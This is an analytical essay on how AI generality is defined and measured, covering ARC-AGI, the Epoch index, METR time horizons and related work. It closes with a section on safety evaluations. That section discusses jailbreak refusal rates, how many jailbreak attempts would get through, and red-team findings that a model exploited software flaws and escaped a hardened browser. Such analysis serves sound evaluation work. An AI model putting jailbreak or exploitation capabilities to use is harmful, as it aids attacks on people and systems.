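Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and three systems all reach the required skill.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | GD / (p + e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
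| Slow learner, which needs everything twice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| System with most of the answer built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Someone who tested only skill would see no difference between them.

The formula still needs a weighting of tasks, and Chollet says that the values ω_T are subjective. The formula is also impossible to compute, because it measures information by Kolmogorov complexity. Because it averages over tasks, a system that learned one task very efficiently would score higher than one that learned a thousand tasks slightly less efficiently, if each were judged only on the tasks it can learn. Chollet avoids this by requiring the systems in a comparison to have the same scope and skill threshold, and similar priors.

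For the priors, he proposes *core knowledge*, the basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry that some developmental psychologists believe humans have from birth. A fair test should require no other prior knowledge, so it should avoid language, arrows and pictures of familiar things such as cats. His test, ARC, contained 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gave about three examples of an input grid and the correct output, and the test-taker had to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

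*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Whether to measure skill or learning depends on what the score is for. Someone who needs a translator tomorrow cares about skill, however the system acquired it, while someone who doesn't know next year's tasks has more reason to care about learning. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also measures learning.

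### One model, two scores

Chollet's formula counts information but not computation, time, energy or risk, which he lists as possible additions. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, which shows how much the conditions of use can matter.

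The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
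| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra did far better, and cost less to run, using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than using the Standard harness with maximum effort. Its score therefore depends on whether preserved reasoning counts as part of the system or as outside help. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, which is an argument for using the adapter when comparing models with people. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models because it gives them all the same interface, and believes a future AGI should be able to cope with that harness.

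Either choice is defensible if it is applied to both sides of a comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still much higher than Sol's score. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for Sol.

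Comparisons of efficiency also depend on which resource is measured. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. But people are far cheaper to run, since ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. The number of actions also doesn't settle which is more efficient in Chollet's terms, because it measures experience within the game, and nobody knows how much relevant information Astra had already picked up in training. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to limit that advantage by relying only on core knowledge, but it can't measure how much of the advantage remains.

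### Humans as the yardstick

Two other well-known definitions take human performance as the standard. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by depth and breadth. For depth, a "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. For breadth, a system is either narrow or general, and a general system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rates AlphaGo, which plays only Go, as a narrow Virtuoso system.

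The word "most" implies a weighting of tasks, which depends on how they are divided. Suppose a system reaches the threshold in translation and bookkeeping but not in medical diagnosis, so it passes two tasks out of three. If we split diagnosis into heart, lung and skin disease, it passes two out of five and no longer qualifies, although the system hasn't changed. The standard is also higher than it sounds, because it compares the system with people who have each skill, and hardly any human is as good as the median professional in all three fields.

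Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose several grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object to treating generality as all or nothing. Their objection is fair, but finer grades still require someone to decide what counts as one task.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more explicit list. The paper defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and is adapted from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

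| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no weighting of the ten domains could put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's score depends heavily on the weighting, and could range from 0% if only memory storage counted to 100% if only mathematics did. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero.

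In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues make almost the same point themselves when they warn that a system could score 90% and still have "amnesia". They call equal weights one of many possible configurations and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

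Their range of tasks is also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they leave out six physical or sensory domains from a standard list of sixteen human abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities but puts half of the total weight on sensory and motor tasks, so a disembodied system with perfect scores in everything else would get 50%.

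Taking the list of domains from psychology prevents anyone from quietly dropping those in which a favourite system fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach with this but adds that covering many domains isn't the same as coping with new conditions. The two human-based definitions disagree about workarounds. Morris and colleagues care about what a system can do, not how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it a "contortion" when a model makes up for missing long-term memory with a very long working memory, or for unreliable recall with a search engine. They argue that such methods are expensive and break down on work that takes days or weeks. If so, longer tasks should expose the weakness without any rule about how a system has to work.

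The table compares the definitions by their four choices.

| Definition | Range | Weighting | Resources | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | Simplicity | Unlimited | Total reward |
| Goertzel | Whatever the user specifies | Whatever the user specifies | Unlimited, or performance per unit of computing | Performance on goals |
| Chollet | Tasks people can learn and value | A subjective value for each task | Priors and experience | Efficiency of learning |
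| Morris and colleagues | Non-physical tasks | "Most" tasks must pass | No stated budget | Skill, including skill at learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains of human cognition | 10% each | Speed is one domain; no overall budget | Skill, including storing new memories |

### Does generality exist only relative to a distribution?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until someone states a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a resource budget. He then lists nine axioms. An AGI must succeed on most tasks, adapt within a task, transfer what it learns, combine skills and withstand small changes. It must also pursue goals, benefit from tools, accurately judge its own chances of success and obey constraints. All nine are relative to the stated distribution or to a distribution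 over goals.

His first theorem says that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof puts all the weight on a task the agent does well, and then all of it on a task the agent does badly. This supports the central claim, but only in the sense that average rainfall depends on which towns we average over. Majumdar wrote the distribution into the definition, so it isn't surprising that the verdict can change with it. (The proof also doesn't check that the agent meets the requirements for transfer and tool use, though an example that met them all would hardly be surprising.)

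The theorem on fragility is weaker than Majumdar's claim that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make an agent fail. The axiom of breadth tolerates a certain share of failures, and the proof works only for changes larger than that share. Tiny changes therefore matter only to agents that are already close to the limit. For example, if the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, any change that moves less than 4% of the probability leaves the agent within the limit.

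According to another theorem, robustness fails if some permitted disturbance harms performance on any share of tasks above zero. This is false, and the proof is invalid, whenever the definition of robustness allows exceptions. For example, a disturbance that harms performance on 1% of tasks doesn't violate a definition that tolerates harm on 5%.

The theorem on transfer is sound, but Majumdar misinterprets it. If an agent practises on n tasks and retains I units of information about them, its average score on those tasks differs from its average score on new ones by at most √(2I/n) in expectation. With 10,000 tasks and 50 units the limit is 0.1, and with half a unit it is 0.01. Majumdar concludes that practice scores are poor evidence when I is small. The inequality implies the opposite, since a small I makes the gap small. The theorem also assumes that both sets of tasks come from the same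 distribution, so it doesn't cover transfer to a different kind of task.

Majumdar's theorem against distribution-independent AGI proves that an agent's lowest average score over all task distributions equals its score on its worst task, since a distribution can put all its weight on that task. But an agent that did well on every task in the family would do well under every distribution, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out distribution-independent AGI. Ruling it out also requires showing that every agent fails on some task in the family. The worst-case no free lunch theorem proves this for learners when the family contains every possible labelling, but not when the family is a list of things people do.

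Majumdar concludes that no finite number of tests can reliably decide whether an agent is AGI under every possible distribution. The proof establishes this only for borderline cases, where no test can dependably distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.0001%. Clearer cases are easy to decide. An agent that fails on 20% of tasks has about one chance in five billion of passing all of 100 randomly drawn tasks.

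The other result is that no program can examine the description of any given agent and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem (roughly, that no program can decide nontrivial questions about the behaviour of *all* programs). But Majumdar's agents have limited computing time, so if the list of tasks is finite too, an evaluator can in principle run an agent on every task and add up the results. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out a single method for all agents but not a proof about one particular agent. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI could never verify that its successor was an improvement.

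A claim of generality always needs a stated range of tasks, but it doesn't always need a distribution over them. "Better than GPT-4 in each of these ten domains" and "at least as good as people at every job on this list" are definite claims without any weights. Majumdar accepts that such standards are clear, but rejects them because adding a single adversarially chosen task can change the verdict. That is a good reason to avoid open-ended lists. Weights are needed to compare systems overall when each does better on some tasks, or to summarize performance in a single number.

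### Whether a human-centred range is arbitrary

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't favour humans. This aim has some merit, because people are poor judges of unfamiliar minds. Chollet admits that we readily see intelligence in language and tool use but not in an octopus's camouflage, even though it is complex and highly adaptable. Majumdar adds that "human-level" isn't a fixed standard, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they have.

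Chollet replies that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and that human-relevant tasks are the only ones we can currently assess meaningfully. The first half of the reply is strong, because equal weights and simplicity weights are choices too, so avoiding reference to humans doesn't make a measure neutral. A range of tasks that people have reason to care about at least has a purpose, and we can criticise it for failing to serve that purpose. The term "human-level" is vague, but it can be made more precise, as the percentiles and the ten domains show.

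But the reply justifies only the range of tasks people care about, which differs from the range of tasks people can do. For example, people care about predicting protein structures, which no unaided human does well. A test built from human abilities doesn't count that ability. It may also give heavy weight to abilities that hardly matter for a particular purpose, such as keeping a musical beat.

Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI alongside AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic, one that could carry out cyberattacks on power grids, and one that could do AI research without human help. They note that some strategically important kinds could arrive before AGI. They also distinguish AGI from AI that is merely profitable, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. An employer, a psychologist and a legislator therefore have good reasons to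 choose different ranges of tasks, and a system that is general over one range may not be general over another.

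## Inference from tested tasks to untested ones

A test suite covers only a few of the tasks in any range we choose. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 tests. If every pattern of passes and failures were equally likely, as in the theorem for learning, its chance of passing test 101 would still be one half. To expect better, we usually have to assume that tasks share some structure, so that systems that do well on some tend to do well on others. We can check this assumption by hiding some results and predicting them from the rest, but only for tasks that someone has already run.

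Random sampling removes the need for this assumption. If the 100 tests are a random sample from a long list of tasks, we can be 95% confident that the model would pass roughly 83% to 95% of the whole list, even if the tasks have nothing in common. But people rarely pick tests at random from the tasks they care about, so most forecasts depend on the tasks sharing structure.

In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) built toy worlds in which this structure can be added or removed. Each world is a ring of 21 cells containing 0 or 1, and one of 256 possible rules updates the cells at every step. A program moves around the ring, changes cells, and earns more reward the more 1s surround it. He ran 400 randomly generated programs under all 256 rules. The average correlation between scores under two rules was 0.125. He suspects that even this small correlation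 came from the shared goal, since a program that writes 1s everywhere does well under most rules. He then let the programs see their rewards and reversed the goal half the time, so that 0s earned the reward. The average correlation fell to 0.004.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on nearly all mental tests are positively correlated. He attributed this to a *general factor*, a single number per person that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. AI systems need not have one. Hernández-Orallo analysed a 2015 competition in which 23 general video-game-playing programs attempted 245 levels from 49 games. The average correlation between levels was only 0.106, so success on one level was only weak evidence of success on another.

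### The Epoch Capabilities Index

By contrast, language models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test) tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the same models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

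Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this agreement to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100%, and the predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

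The index puts GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Suppose GPT-4o scores 20% on a new benchmark and o1 scores 50%. These two results fix the benchmark's difficulty at 2.28 and its steepness at about 2.7, and the formula then predicts 73% for GPT-5. Without any results from the benchmark, the index predicts only how the three models will rank.

The formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. This is a good fit for a formula that describes each model with one number. But the same scores determined the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties, so the fit is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new scores would be.

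A more demanding test used a different kind of measurement, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks it in a regularly updated chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between capability and horizon using about 60% of the models with known horizons, then checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. However, the capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 a year, and horizons have grown too. Any two quantities that rise over time will be correlated, so we would also want to know how well release date alone predicts a model's horizon.

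The index's errors show some of what it misses. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The index also does not measure speed or price. Because it uses each benchmark's average score instead of answers to individual questions, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles that benchmark's weight, even though the questions are the same.

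### One factor or several

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the same data. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then another that captures the most of what is left. The first sum captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive, as expected of a general factor. The second captured only slightly more variation than it would in random data of the same shape. It was high for models that were good at office tasks and using computers but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

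Other analyses disagree about the number of factors. According to the ADeLe Team, an evaluation group that includes Hernández-Orallo, one 2023 study found three factors and another found one. A 2024 measure by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto also combined many scores but, unlike that of Ho and colleagues, assumed a relationship with training compute. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks and found that the table of scores was effectively of rank 2, meaning that two numbers per model and two per benchmark reproduce most of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It treats this both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

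A factor describes differences among the systems tested, which makes the disagreement less surprising. The ADeLe Team explain that an ability can't appear as a factor if nearly all the systems have it or nearly all lack it, because it doesn't make their scores differ. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. An analysis of models like these would not find a memory factor, however badly the lack of memory affected their work. So finding one factor doesn't mean that models have only one ability, and that factor may be a poor guide to tasks that depend on an ability they all lack.

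Comparing old models with new ones also inflates correlations, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Suppose three new models come 1st, 2nd and 3rd on one test and 3rd, 2nd and 1st on another, while three old models come 4th, 5th and 6th on the first and 6th, 5th and 4th on the second. Each generation's order is reversed from one test to the other, but the rank correlation over all six models is 0.54. This correlation is useful for predicting how much better next year's models will be, but not for choosing between two models released this month.

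Spearman also found that the average correlation between tests was lower in a group of normal ability (0.47) than in a group of low ability (0.78). If the same were true of AI, tests would become a worse guide to untested tasks as systems improved. Later researchers have suggested that the effect in people is a statistical artefact, and Hernández-Orallo found no clear sign of it in the video games or the toy worlds.

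### Deep or contingent

Even a strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability governs performance on many tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

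The explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that developers haven't worked on. If the factor is deep, a model with a higher index should be better at those tasks too. If it is contingent, there is no particular reason to expect this.

Epoch treats the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and other multi-step work, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, since a deep ability would make much of that data unnecessary. But developers may buy it because training on it improves performance on other tasks. This evidence does not settle the question, and the truth could easily lie between the two explanations.

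### Time horizons outside software

METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR (2026) revised the suite and re-estimated the time horizons of models from 2023 onwards. In the long-run trend, horizons still doubled every 196 days. The trend therefore doesn't depend much on which software tasks are in the suite, but this result isn't evidence about other kinds of work.

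METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from published results on nine benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving system. The levels in the table are for early 2025 and are long out of date, but the differences between domains are still informative.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
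| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

A model with a horizon of 100 minutes on software might therefore have managed only one to two and a half minutes on the computer-use tasks. Part of the gap may have been due to a single weakness. OSWorld is one of the two computer-use benchmarks, and its developers found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. As an example of a longer horizon, Epoch AI points out that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

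The growth rates support a general factor better than the levels do, since horizons grew at least exponentially in every domain METR could measure. But horizons doubled about every three months on one mathematics contest and every 20 months in self-driving. At those rates, the mathematics horizon would grow about a hundredfold while the self-driving horizon doubled. Someone who knows only the software trend can reasonably expect progress on a different kind of task, but can't work out when a model will be able to do it.

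In some domains, the time a task takes isn't a good measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for a large difference in length. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success did not correlate significantly with the job's price. To predict success on a new task, we need to know what makes it difficult for the model.

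### Rating the demands of each item

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, approach this by rating each test item on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. For example, a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it needs no more mathematical ability. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with descriptions and examples for each level. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

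A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items that demand no more than that level on the other scales. These measurements are meant to explain failures as well as predict them. In an example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

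The predictions came from a statistical program trained separately for each of 15 language models. It used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy as the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and so would predicting the model's average score for every item.

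| Items to predict | Accuracy | Typical gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

This is the most direct evidence here that results on tested tasks carry over to untested ones. A predictor based on a fine-tuned language model did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84), but slightly worse on new tasks (0.79) and much worse on new benchmarks. An item's demands therefore seem to carry over better than whatever the fine-tuned model learned from the wording.

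Accuracy still fell as the items became less familiar. On new benchmarks it dropped by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and by at most 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard items. This explanation is plausible but untested. The new benchmarks were also still popular text benchmarks, with few tasks that require acting over many steps. Six of the scales gave comparable accuracy, so it is unclear how many are necessary.

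The ratings suggest another reason why benchmarks correlate. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also draws considerably on several other abilities. If most benchmarks mix abilities in this way, they will tend to rank models similarly even when their names suggest they measure different things.

The ADeLe Team, who developed the scales, criticise Epoch's index because its scale can shift when the models and benchmarks in the data change. Their own ability scores don't depend on other models' results, but they are limited to a chosen list of abilities, and an ability missing from the list can't contribute to predictions.

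### Selection, preparation and fresh tasks

Benchmark designers need tasks that people can solve and score, and a benchmark attracts little interest unless it separates current models. Both requirements can inflate the correlations between benchmark scores. METR notes that tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, so the same training methods may raise scores on all of them. It adds that people may choose domains where they expect rapid progress. Researchers are also likely to think a benchmark is broken if it ranks a weak model above a strong one, and they may drop it before it can lower the average correlation.

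Selection can also make models look less general than they are on ordinary work. Some designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention. The net effect of selection is unknown, although it probably inflates the correlations between the benchmarks in the index.

Preparation is a more serious problem, because developers train their models on tasks that resemble well-known benchmarks. If all the leading companies prepare for the same tests, the scores will rise together even if the abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI tries to prevent this in *Mystery Game Puzzles* by keeping the game secret. The benchmark has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the single best move in each. The format closely follows Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, for which developers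 can prepare.

The case for a general factor would be stronger if the index predicted the order of models on the secret game as well as it does on chess, particularly among models released at about the same time. The case would be weaker if models with similar index values did equally well at chess but very differently on the secret game, since that would suggest that the chess scores depended on preparation. Small differences would mean little, because a score near 50% on 100 positions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Human results on the chess puzzles are also noisy. A player rated 2035 solved 15 of 20, as many as a player rated 2400, while one rated 2265 solved only 10.

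A secret board game is still fairly close to what models have been trained on. Management and nursing, which METR describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are a harder test because existing benchmarks leave out most of their key skills. Researchers could draw tasks at random from a list of what managers and nurses do, publish the index's predictions, and only then test the models. If the correlations among models of the same age stayed near 0.7, the case for a general factor would be much stronger. If they fell to around 0.1, as in the video-game competition, the index would mainly summarize what developers have worked on.

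Neither result would fully distinguish the deep explanation from the contingent one, because developers may have trained on similar work without saying so. A developer could test the explanations better by training one copy of a model intensively on a single field, such as programming, and comparing it with an untouched copy on unrelated tasks. The trained copy should improve on most of those tasks if the deep explanation is right, but only in programming and closely related work if the contingent one is.

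## Task choice in safety assessments

Even if a general score predicted performance on most untested tasks well, it could be a poor guide to danger. Tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, such as designing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid, are a tiny share of what people ask AI systems to do, and the people who attempt them often choose them because they are so harmful.

Suppose a test suite has 95 ordinary tasks and 5 hazardous ones, and two models attempt all of them with their safeguards off.

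| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved, out of 95 | 76 | 71 |
| Hazardous tasks solved, out of 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Score if all tasks count equally | 76% | 76% |
| Score if the hazardous tasks have half the weight | 40% | 87% |

An employer would slightly prefer A, while a regulator would worry much more about B. A third model that solved 75 ordinary tasks and one hazardous task would also score 76%. If that hazardous task was making a pandemic virus, the third model might be nearly as dangerous as B.

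One way to weight tasks is by expected harm, which is how often people attempt a task, times the model's chance of success, times the damage. Suppose one request in a billion is a serious attempt at an attack that would cause $200 billion of damage. This task would add $200 of expected damage to the average request if the model always succeeded, and $2 if it succeeded 1% of the time.

How often people attempt a hazardous task depends on the model. Few will plan an attack around a system that can't carry it out, but more may try once they hear of one that can. Past usage is therefore a poor guide to how much weight hazardous tasks should get in an average. An average over typical tasks measures how useful a model will be in ordinary work, but to find out whether it could enable particular harms, assessors can ask the worst-case question of whether it can do any task on a list of hazards. The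 list has to be restricted, because for any behaviour we can invent a possible task in which that behaviour does harm.

### What a sample can establish

If a model could do 1% of some large set of tasks, it would fail all 300 tasks drawn independently from that set with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So a tester who sees no success in 300 draws can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. If none of n draws succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million tasks.

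The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If one request in 1,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of containing no hazardous requests. Such a test would usually fail to distinguish a model that can do every hazardous task from one that can do none. Sampling from a catalogue of hazardous tasks avoids this problem, but attackers don't choose their tasks at random from such a catalogue.

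A rate of 1% may not be reassuring either. By the same arithmetic, an attacker with an independent 1% chance on each attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight attempts would be enough for a better than even chance. (OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so getting past the model's refusal isn't the same as getting away with it.)

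### Thresholds for particular hazards

Developers mostly start from a particular harm, work out which abilities would make it much easier to cause, and test for those abilities rather than trying to sample from everything a model might do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training to create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human intervention |
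| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

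A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to identify a way for AI to cause the harm and devise tests to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

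These criteria are a task weighting, and they leave out some serious hazards. OpenAI moved political persuasion to other policies because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Nuclear weapons are only a "research category", partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. Requiring tests makes sense in a document about testing, but hazards that are hard to measure can get less attention as a result.

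OpenAI tests models at their strongest settings, with refusals mostly removed, and treats the results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities. This suits a worst-case assessment, since an attacker may find a better way to use the model than the testers did.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, making it the first model to get that label. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests models on turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI put together a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led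 tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first requires success against "many" hardened systems, and no fixed number of tests can settle what counts as many. OpenAI accepts that deciding whether a model has reached the level involves judgement as well as scores.

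An outside assessment reached a somewhat different conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could threaten real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because they depend on which targets the testers chose and how well defended a "hardened" target has to be. Irregular's separate scores are also more informative than their average:

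| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Average | 77% | 84% |

The average rose by seven points, but an attacker whose main difficulty is staying hidden would have gained almost nothing.

The thresholds can change. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Under the 2025 version, OpenAI will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, strengthened its protections, and then judged them sufficient for release.

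Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

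Small changes in the wording of a threshold can change which models meet it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. The revised version requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saved such a team a year of work without replacing any of its specialists might meet the old description and not the new one.

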